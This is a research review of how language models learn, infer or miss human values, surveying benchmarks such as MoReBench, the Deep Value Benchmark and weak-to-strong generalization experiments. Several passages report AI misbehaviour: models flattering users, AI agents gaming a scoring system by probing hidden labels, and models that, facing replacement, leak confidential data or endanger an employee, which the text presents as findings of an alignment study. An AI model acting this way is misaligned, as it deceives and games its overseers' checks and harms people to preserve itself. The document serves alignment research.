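MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are meant to measure how well a model satisfies people's preferences. Because people prefer correct answers, a model can score higher on them by getting better at programming, without learning anything new about its users. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when developers present such gains as progress on safety.

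The ETHICS result fits the view that systems learn common values by learning to predict people. In the sycophancy result, models with more knowledge of morality also flattered users more, which fits the view that training corrects beliefs more reliably than values. The trend was almost the same in base models (−65.6%), which have had no training on human feedback, so raters' liking for agreement may not explain it. Models that predict text well may also be better at detecting a user's opinion and producing text that agrees with it.

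These correlations can't show which part of training was responsible, because the more capable models were generally also trained with more computing power. MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so that ranking is weak evidence. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that every test of moral behaviour will be independent of capability, and recommend measuring the correlation for each test.

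### Dilemmas with more than one good answer

ETHICS leaves out cases on which people disagree. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Because no single verdict is correct, *MoReBench* grades the reasoning.

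Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion names something a response should include or avoid, with a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma, and a language model judged which ones a response met. As a check, other experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour one side.

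Chiu and colleagues then tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 500 of the dilemmas. The models' results correlated only weakly with their scores in mathematics, programming, general reasoning and user preference (between −0.245 and 0.216). The models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logical reasoning, such as explaining how one consideration outweighs another. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, but the results for individual models average to the higher figures.) Chiu and colleagues conclude that the large improvements in mathematics and code have not fully carried over to moral situations.

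Bigger models didn't reliably do better either. The smallest model scored highest in three of the five model families, and a middle-sized one in the other two. Chiu and colleagues suspect that large models lose points because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But Ashkinaze and colleagues found that larger models were slightly less likely to follow the value behind a person's choices.

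The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the study could have missed a fairly strong link. The models were also all fairly capable, whereas Ren and colleagues included some very weak ones. The effect of capability is harder to detect among models that are similarly capable.

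The researchers also graded mainly the models' thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers of closed models usually release only summaries of these traces, which may leave out points from the full trace. This seems to have affected the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 26.9% of the criteria for logical reasoning, the lowest of any model, but it came first out of 13 when other researchers later graded written answers to the same dilemmas.

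Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, also argue for grading a model's reasoning, because a model can reach a good verdict by matching patterns in its training data and then fail in an unfamiliar situation. In their framework, a moral adviser turns an abstract value such as loyalty into a rule for the situation at hand, then checks the likely consequences of each action against that rule. They found large differences between open models. The models' most persistent weakness was abductive reasoning, or inferring a plausible explanation from incomplete evidence. A system needs this to work out why a patient keeps choosing certain doctors.

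### Who writes the answer key

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed MoReBench and came to a much more favourable conclusion. They point out that an open-ended answer is unlikely to include every relevant consideration, so an omission doesn't prove that a model is unaware of something. They therefore gave models the same task as the experts, which was to write the grading criteria for a dilemma. A language model then checked how many of the experts' points appeared in each model's list. These are the results for 100 dilemmas, together with the scores that the models' ordinary answers received:

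| Model | Experts' points covered by its criteria | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

Llama 3.2 3B is very small by current standards, yet it covered 81.2% of what the experts had written. Perhaps models acquire this knowledge early and further scale adds little. That would fit Reblitz-Richardson's finding that a 1-billion-parameter model could distinguish moral from neutral sentences after a small part of its training.

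The measure may also be lenient. The judge only had to find the gist of each expert point somewhere in the model's list, and many points apply to almost any dilemma, such as who is affected, what could go wrong and what remains uncertain. A small model could cover many of these with stock phrases. Researchers could test this by scoring a general checklist written by someone who hadn't seen the dilemma. The closer the checklist came to the small model's 81.2% coverage of the experts' points, the weaker the evidence would be that the model had understood each case.

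Leniency probably explains at least part of the result, because Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either way, coverage barely distinguishes weak models from strong ones, so we can learn little from it about whether capability methods have improved anything. The ordinary answers distinguish them better, with the three frontier models scoring between 68 and 72 and the small ones between 53 and 59. Frontier models seem to be better at raising relevant points without being asked for a complete list, though later training in how to answer questions may explain this as much as greater capability does.

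Zhu and Lazar also questioned the experts' criteria. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but many are more demanding. Some combine two requirements, and others also specify how a response must express the point. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas and rewrite those that broke this rule, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. They altered 44% of the criteria, which raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, reached 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2.

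The models' answers were the same before and after the answer key was rewritten. Frontier models look mediocre when scored with the original key, and a model with 4 billion parameters looks excellent when scored with the rewritten one.

Holding the experts to their own instructions is fair, but if the answer key includes only points that most good answers make, a model gets no credit for noticing something most of them miss. Noticing such things is how a model would show sensitivity to a non-obvious value. AI models also wrote the new criteria that other AI models then met, so both may have the same blind spots.

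On the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most unique points, 11 models together raised 5,748 considerations that were missing from the experts' lists, and the experts raised 2,542 that were missing from the models' lists. Many of the models' extra considerations were about how to write a good analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations. The experts more often raised concrete effects on someone's career, relationships or institutions. An adviser can structure an argument well and still overlook something people care about, such as what a decision would do to a friendship.

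Both versions of the key also list what informed outsiders think is important. A particular person facing the unappealing meal may care about something on neither list.

### Learning preferences from a weaker teacher

Finished models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't show what any one method taught them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the same technique to three kinds of task in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people.

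They first trained a small model on correct labels. This model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on its labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. Their measure was

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

where the teacher is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half of the gap.

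The experiment almost directly tests Wentworth's hope that a model trained on flawed data about human values would use the better concept it already had. A student can do better than its teacher if it treats the teacher's labels as a rough indication of the task, but not if it copies the teacher's mistakes.

On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when training included an extra term that favoured its own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. On reward modelling, which was based on people's choices between ChatGPT answers, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

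The remedies also worked unevenly. Using a series of models of intermediate size, each teaching the next, helped with chess but made no difference to reward modelling. Training the student on the conversations without their ratings improved its recovery on reward modelling by roughly 10–20%. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent the comparisons reward modelling requires in a form that training can easily use.

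This counts against the idea that a little imperfect data is enough to connect a model to human preferences it already understands. But the "correct" labels for reward modelling were people's ratings, so the ceiling was a good imitation of the raters. If the raters liked confident answers too much, a student that better understood what would help them would have lost points for it. The low figure shows that the students recovered the raters' preferences poorly, and those preferences may differ from the raters' values.

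The comparison with human supervisors may also be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, and so may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a smaller model. GPT-4 had also probably seen tasks like these in pretraining, which would have made them easier to learn from poor labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the problem with newer models. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which tried their own ideas, shared the results and recovered 97% within five days.

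So a student can recover nearly all of the gap on human preferences, at least on one dataset. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each submission returned a score based on the true labels. Some agents worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. People couldn't provide such a score in situations they can't judge themselves. The best method transferred to checking mathematics and code, but another method failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved predictions of which answers people found helpful by only half a point, which was within the noise.

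Other researchers have found that reward models struggle even with new data about a quality they were trained to judge. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student models on weak labels from one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested them on other datasets about the same quality. In one case, the student outperformed its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on data like its training data, but by only 0.52 points on another dataset.

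Le and colleagues suspected that training was overwriting more general knowledge from pretraining, so they penalised the student for moving too far from its original internal representations. In one test, this raised the student's advantage over the teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The improvement supports the view that pretraining gives models a broad understanding of preferences, and suggests that narrow training can damage it. But the penalty didn't always work, and one student trained with it still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on unfamiliar data.

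Reward models also make errors when users want different kinds of answer to the same request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 such cases, and the best model picked the right response only 49.27% of the time.

### Training on mathematics or code

Researchers can also train a model on mathematics or code and compare its judgement before and after. They still disagree about how much such training improves performance on other ordinary tasks, let alone judgements about values. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares a model's gain on other tasks with its gain in mathematics. It found that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred better than supervised fine-tuning, which often lowered scores on tasks that need little reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning damages other skills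 less than supervised fine-tuning does, but finds only limited gains outside mathematics. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* described the extent of transfer as still "actively debated".

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer to conversation. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. Some copies solved mathematics problems, and others answered open-ended requests. The reward came either from a checking program or from a reward model. The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons that each copy won against another model's answers, with a language model as judge:

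| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifiable reward raised AlpacaEval scores 45% as much as training on open-ended requests did, and Arena-Hard scores 71% as much. But a similar model trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions, from many subjects, scored about the same in conversation as the one trained on mathematics alone.

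Part of the early gain may come from the base model learning to answer a question clearly. Training on mathematics seems not to have taught the model what people look for in an answer that has no single correct form. Answer length and formatting explain little of the difference, since a large gap remained on Arena-Hard after the researchers adjusted for both. Training on open-ended requests improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model already favours correct reasoning, which fits the close link Ren and colleagues found between preference tests and capability.

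Neither conversation test measures values very directly. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested moral reasoning before and after training on code. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 programming examples and another on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as summaries and answers to factual questions.

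The original model scored 58.0% on 67 English scenarios involving moral uncertainty. A copy trained on code scored 71.9%, and a copy trained on helpfulness scored 46.4%. The copy trained on code did much better at explaining trade-offs and reducing harm. On a separate English test of concern for animals, the copy trained on code scored about the same as the original model (65.2% compared with 60.2%), while the copy trained on helpfulness scored 35.7%.

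There are good reasons to doubt that programming practice improved moral reasoning here, even though it appears to have. When the researchers added the same scenarios in Malay and Hindi, the two copies scored almost the same, 51.2% for the one trained on code and 52.3% for the one trained on helpfulness. Seawell and colleagues attribute this mainly to language. The copy trained on code replied in Hindi more often when asked in Hindi, and both copies wrote worse answers in Hindi than in English.

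The training examples also differed in length and style, which could account for part of the gap. Many of the answers in the helpfulness data are short, and a model that learns to answer briefly will explain fewer trade-offs, whatever it knows about them. The experiment used one small model and one AI judge, and the group that ran it, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, also made the animal texts and the animal test. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning damaged compassion for animals more than fine-tuning had. Training on code still did less harm than training on helpfulness, with scores of 30.3% and 15.4% respectively. But the reward for code came from a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show what verifiable rewards would do.

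Reinforcement learning methods developed for mathematics also work well on moral questions when people supply the criteria for a good answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, applied these methods using MoReBench's criteria as the reward. A response gained points for meeting the positive criteria and lost points for meeting the negative ones. With the best method, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.37 to 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The models learned to satisfy criteria that philosophers had already written, so the result shows that the method transfers to moral questions, but not whether skill at mathematics would have produced any of the same improvement.

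On moral questions, algorithms that simply maximize reward did at least as well as algorithms that preserve a variety of good answers, which Zhang and colleagues had expected to be necessary. High-scoring answers to the dilemmas were also more alike than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems, although people disagree far more about dilemmas. The scoring criteria may explain this, because a response that covers every consideration they list will score well whichever conclusion it reaches.

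## Whether models infer the value behind a choice or copy its surface pattern

MoReBench's dilemmas fully describe what is at stake, but the healthcare assistant has only a list of bookings and must infer the reason behind them. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark to test this ability. They showed language models a series of choices that fitted a value and a surface pattern equally well, then offered a new choice in which the value and the pattern matched different options.

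### How the benchmark works

The benchmark uses eleven values. Six are duties from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as respect for tradition. The surface features are 20 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. The researchers generated candidates with GPT-4o and kept pairs that crowdworkers rated as shallow and in which neither side seemed clearly better.

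In one item, a user chooses between AI assistants for legal work. In every example, one assistant tries to prevent harm and sends frequent updates, while the other corrects past mistakes and reports only when necessary. The user always picks the first, which may be because she cares about preventing harm or just because she likes frequent updates.

The test question swaps the features, so one assistant now tries to prevent harm but interrupts only when it has to, and the other fixes errors and sends frequent updates. A model is following the value if it predicts that she will choose the first assistant, and the surface feature if it predicts the second.

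Ashkinaze and colleagues made 400 such combinations of values, features and settings. They wrote ten test questions for each combination and asked each question after 5, 20 and 40 examples, for a total of 12,000 prompts. Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers to these prompts.

The models followed the value in 30% of cases, and every model did so less than half the time. The number of examples made almost no difference (31% with the fewest and 30% with 20 or 40). Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the larger model did better in two of the five same-family pairs.

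The researchers then tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 questions. One asked the model to reason step by step in about 50 words before answering. The other told it to go by the user's underlying values whenever these conflicted with her shallow preferences. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the value:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
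|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 21 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 21 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 30 | 36 |

Reasoning lowered the overall rate to 25%, apparently because the models' rationales often focused on the surface features. The explicit instruction raised the rate only to 33%.

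Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42% of the time. They were more likely to follow values that they rated as uncommon and distinctive. This is only a correlation, but it is mildly encouraging for people with unusual values, because models may detect those values more easily than a consistent preference for honesty.

### What a rate of 30% means

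The 30% is best understood as a measure of which explanation models lean towards when the examples fit both equally well. The other 70% aren't errors, since the examples don't logically require either answer. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) used a similar design to measure which of two simpler features a model leans towards. For instance, a model might see examples in which all the positive reviews are about films and all the negative ones about restaurants, then have to sort a positive review of a restaurant.

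Favouring the surface feature can be sensible, because a user who has chosen frequent updates 40 times may well choose them again, whatever else she cares about. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-aligned prediction isn't always the reasonable one, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rate. Extra examples probably wouldn't help much, just as more bookings with talkative family doctors wouldn't help the patient's assistant.

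The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, because the prompt specified which kind of reason to follow and the models still went against it two thirds of the time. They may have failed to identify the value in the examples, or they may have classified the features as shallow or deep differently from the researchers, since a preference for frequent updates could look like a concern for transparency.

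Two easier tasks suggest that the models could recognise the values. In one, the researchers named the value a user preferred and asked which of two options she would choose. Models picked the expected option 95% of the time and crowdworkers 91%. In the other, the researchers described each option's combination of value and surface feature and asked which option was which. Models scored 99% and people 98%, but this is weaker evidence because the surface feature alone could distinguish the options. The first task is good evidence that the main difficulty is inferring a value that nobody has named.

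The wording of the options probably made the surface features easier to find. Ashkinaze and colleagues had a language model write the options and told it not to name the values, but they didn't forbid it to name the surface features. In the legal item, every option mentions updates or feedback, while the wording of the user's concern about harm varies, with phrases such as avoiding pitfalls, legal risks or mistakes. In the test question, the assistant meant to correct past errors looks for "potential" ones, which sounds a lot like preventing harm. A model could follow the surface feature by matching words, but to follow the value it would need to recognize what the descriptions of harm had in common.

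Nobody knows how well people would predict a user's choice from the examples alone, because the crowdworkers did only the two easier tasks. If people also followed the surface feature 70% of the time, the models would be interpreting choices as people do.

### Newer models and fine-tuning

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025 and learned about each user only from examples in the prompt. No one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models or on models fine-tuned for the task, so the rate for current systems is unknown. Research on related problems gives some idea of what to expect from fine-tuning.

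*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines accidental patterns that models pick up from their fine-tuning data. In one case, models learned to drop their usual opening line when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The paper compares three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data. The smallest picked up such patterns most consistently, but all three learned them.

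*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that standard methods for training reward models soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew, because the additional comparisons reinforced the models' reliance on misleading features. The paper's own method, which also uses people's stated reasons for their choices, continued to improve. It worked about as well when a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons as when half did.

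*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead trains models on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. Training on a tie between a long answer and a short one should make the model less likely to reward length.

Models may also have more information about people's reasons than their predictions suggest. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations of a choice when asked in text. Step-by-step reasoning had poor results in the Deep Value Benchmark, but both explanations are reasonable there, so a model can explain the user's choices well by her liking for updates.

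### Leanings that reward models inherit

When people's comparisons fit several sets of values, something else has to determine which set a reward model adopts. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on comparisons, so the language model's leanings could be one influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those leanings survive the training.

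Researchers tested ten public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded the score of every possible one-token answer. They then compared the scores of words about agency (achieving one's own goals), such as "success", with those of words about communion (close relationships), such as "friends".

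Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten answers that a Gemma-based model scored highest included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same comparisons, and the Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" while the Gemma version gave them to variants of "Love".

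Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models. To measure it, they gave each possible answer the score

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the answer and q is the probability that Llama gives it. An answer with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 50% in Llama would score 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48. The first factor keeps the score close to zero for answers that neither model would give. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, at 0.50. "Love" had the lowest of any word, at −0.39. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

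The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In a series of runs on another dataset, overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. After that many, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

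The same human choices produced reward models with different values, which is strong evidence that pretraining determines some of what the comparisons leave open. The view that systems learn values by predicting people depends on pretraining having this kind of influence, but also on pretraining supplying the right values. Two models that differ on love and freedom can't both match the raters. However, one-word answers are very different from normal use. The comparisons may also have contained little that was relevant to love and freedom, so training may have had little chance to correct the difference.

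### Irrelevant details in moral judgements

Surface features can also change a model's judgement of what is right. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short texts and images that should have no bearing on a moral question. The texts were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, describing for example a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers placed the texts and images before moral scenarios and measured how much the probabilities of a model's answers changed. They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and three open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

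In scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 30 percentage points. In scenarios where both actions broke some moral rule, the texts moved the four models' answers by an average of 10 to 21 points. When Gemma 3 4B judged people's everyday behaviour, unpleasant texts raised its probability of calling an action wrong by 48 points.

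The unpleasantness of a text explains only part of this. In the obvious cases, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the moral action by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did, so most of Llama's 30-point fall came from adding any text at all. Gemma's harsher judgements of other people are better evidence that mood has an effect, because Gemma was 53 points more likely to call an action wrong after unpleasant texts than after neutral ones. With longer scenarios from Reddit, the texts still changed the models' verdicts, but not in a consistent direction.

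Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and in two models it made the effect larger. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to Qwen3 4B. In one case, after reading about a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, the model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood and took this into account when answering an unrelated moral question. It seems to have been predicting what an annoyed person would do instead of working out what that person should do.

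Shaw and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from their training text, where people often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. Earlier psychology experiments found that people were also less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. If that explanation is right, the models have learned about people's lapses along with their values. But GPT-4.1 was consistently less affected than the small models, and the researchers tested nothing newer, so the effect may be much weaker in current frontier models.

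### Inferring one person's preferences from her history

The most direct evidence on current models comes from tests in which they must infer what one person wants from a long record. In *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 42 people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days, including meals, work, shopping and entertainment. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about preferences they might never have stated. The researchers then asked 54 models to predict those answers.

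With no information about a person, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so general patterns in what people like are enough to do somewhat better than chance. With the full log, the average rose to 47.2%, and the best model reached 55.0%. When the researchers added a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 73.2%.

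More capable models usually did better here, unlike in the Deep Value Benchmark. With all the extra information, the three GPT-6 models scored 64.5%, 67.0% and 73.2%, in order of size. Claude Opus improved less steadily, falling from 64.5% in version 4.5 to 59.9% in version 4.8 before reaching 69.5% in version 5.5. *ComPASS* (2026), a test of AI companions, also found an advantage for large models. A record of past conversations helped models with more than 100 billion parameters suit a user's preferences, but it made small general-purpose models worse at this. A small model trained specially for the task did benefit from the record.

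The 55% figure probably overstates what models can learn from behaviour. Language models wrote about half of the events in each log to fill gaps, and used information from the person's survey to plant clues about her preferences. When Zhang and colleagues removed these events, four models' accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points. The full log had added only about 12 points on average, so for some models the real events may have contributed little.

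There is no human score for comparison here either. Zhang and colleagues argue that a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than she does. That is true, but a stranger's score would still help show how much can be learned from the same log. If a careful reader also scored 55%, the limit would be the information in the log, not the model's ability. People can infer some unstated preferences. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), human testers did well on 200 questions that required this, although this was a deliberately easy version of the test.

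A model might predict every survey answer without identifying a person's values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing whether a component that predicts people's choices reflects a stable value by checking whether it also predicts answers to new questions and by asking people whether its label is right.

A person's preferences may also change without her saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users who each talk to an assistant for six months. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never mentions the new preference. The model has to choose which of five replies would suit the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old one.

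Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main comparison, with 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. They were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Choosing outdated preferences therefore accounts for a small part of their errors.

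Li and colleagues looked more closely at two newer models, using 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Models in the Deep Value Benchmark also did better when told what the user wanted. But even with the added sentence, Astra got about half of the questions wrong, so failing to infer the change was not its only difficulty.

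People did well on an easier version of the task. When three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Still, it can be reasonable to assume that a preference has survived such an event. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks, who rated six preferences before and after events in their lives. Only 17.5% of the events produced large changes in two to five of the six. In the benchmark, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed, so a model calibrated to how often real people's preferences change would start at a disadvantage.

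Both benchmarks mostly test everyday preferences. *AI and My Values* (2026) comes closer to testing values. A language model inferred each participant's values from casual conversations and drew a chart of them, and a standard values questionnaire produced a second chart. When participants compared the two without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. They often said that their conversations had covered too little of their lives. Some of the quarter who preferred the model's chart realised that they had misunderstood the questionnaire.

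## Whether training on narrow examples spreads to values it never covered

Developers can't show a model every situation it will meet, so they train it on a limited set of examples and hope it learns the value behind them. But the examples may fit several values, as the patient's bookings do.

Several teams have trained models on narrow sets of examples and measured the models' behaviour in areas the training didn't cover. Their results also bear on the argument that current training teaches a large collection of special cases. If that were all a model learned, training it to give honest health advice shouldn't stop it from cheating on programming tasks.

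### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned models to express particular tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these tastes because she likes things that are cheap and easy to find, because she likes American things, or just because she likes those cheeses. The fine-tuning examples fit all three explanations.

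Li and colleagues wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other attributed them to attachment to America. The researchers then took two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained each on synthetic documents discussing a different spec. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Finally, they fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences.

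The copies extended their preferences differently. The one that had read about affordability consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the one that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Identical examples can therefore teach different values, depending on what a model has learned about the reasons for them. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how the documents and the examples combine. Suppose the documents about affordability make it 30% likely that affordability explains the preferences, 3% likely that attachment to America does, and 67% likely that the tastes are unconnected. Unconnected tastes could have taken many other forms, so suppose either value is nine times as likely as they are to produce these exact preferences. After the cheese examples, affordability is about 74% likely, America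 7% and unconnected tastes 18%. The examples make it much more likely that some value lies behind the preferences, but affordability is still ten times as likely as America.

Training doesn't literally follow this calculation, but the experiment showed a similar pattern. Copies of the model that read the documents but never trained on cheese extended the value less well than copies that did both.

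This is good evidence that developers can control what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but much weaker evidence that a model can find the right value by itself, because the documents stated the value outright. The equivalent in the healthcare example would be telling the assistant why the patient chose her doctors. If developers were wrong about the reason, the same technique would help spread their mistake.

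### Misconduct at work

Li and colleagues then tested whether midtraining would help with a more serious problem. In their tests, a model handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it and that it could prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were very different. They were short conversations in which the model answered a single message, with no tools and no opportunity to prevent its replacement.

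The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often two larger models misbehaved. The middle column is for models that trained on examples with written reasoning but did not read the documents:

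| Model | Before | Examples with reasoning | Documents and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents made a very large difference to the older model and a smaller one to the newer model. Models that had read them did as well as other models trained on 10 to 60 times as much fine-tuning data. But with as many as 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without the documents. Enough of these examples may therefore work as well as the documents, at least on this test.

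Developers disagree about whether models need clear rules or an understanding of the values behind them. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specs based on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the reasons for each rule. The third split each rule into many narrower ones, which made it as long as the second.

Both longer specs reduced misconduct, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are generally better than more specific rules. Explanations did more to reduce one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with the plain rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. When a rule comes without a reason, a model has to infer its purpose, and it can infer one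 that justifies the harmful action.

### Correct conduct and the reasons for it

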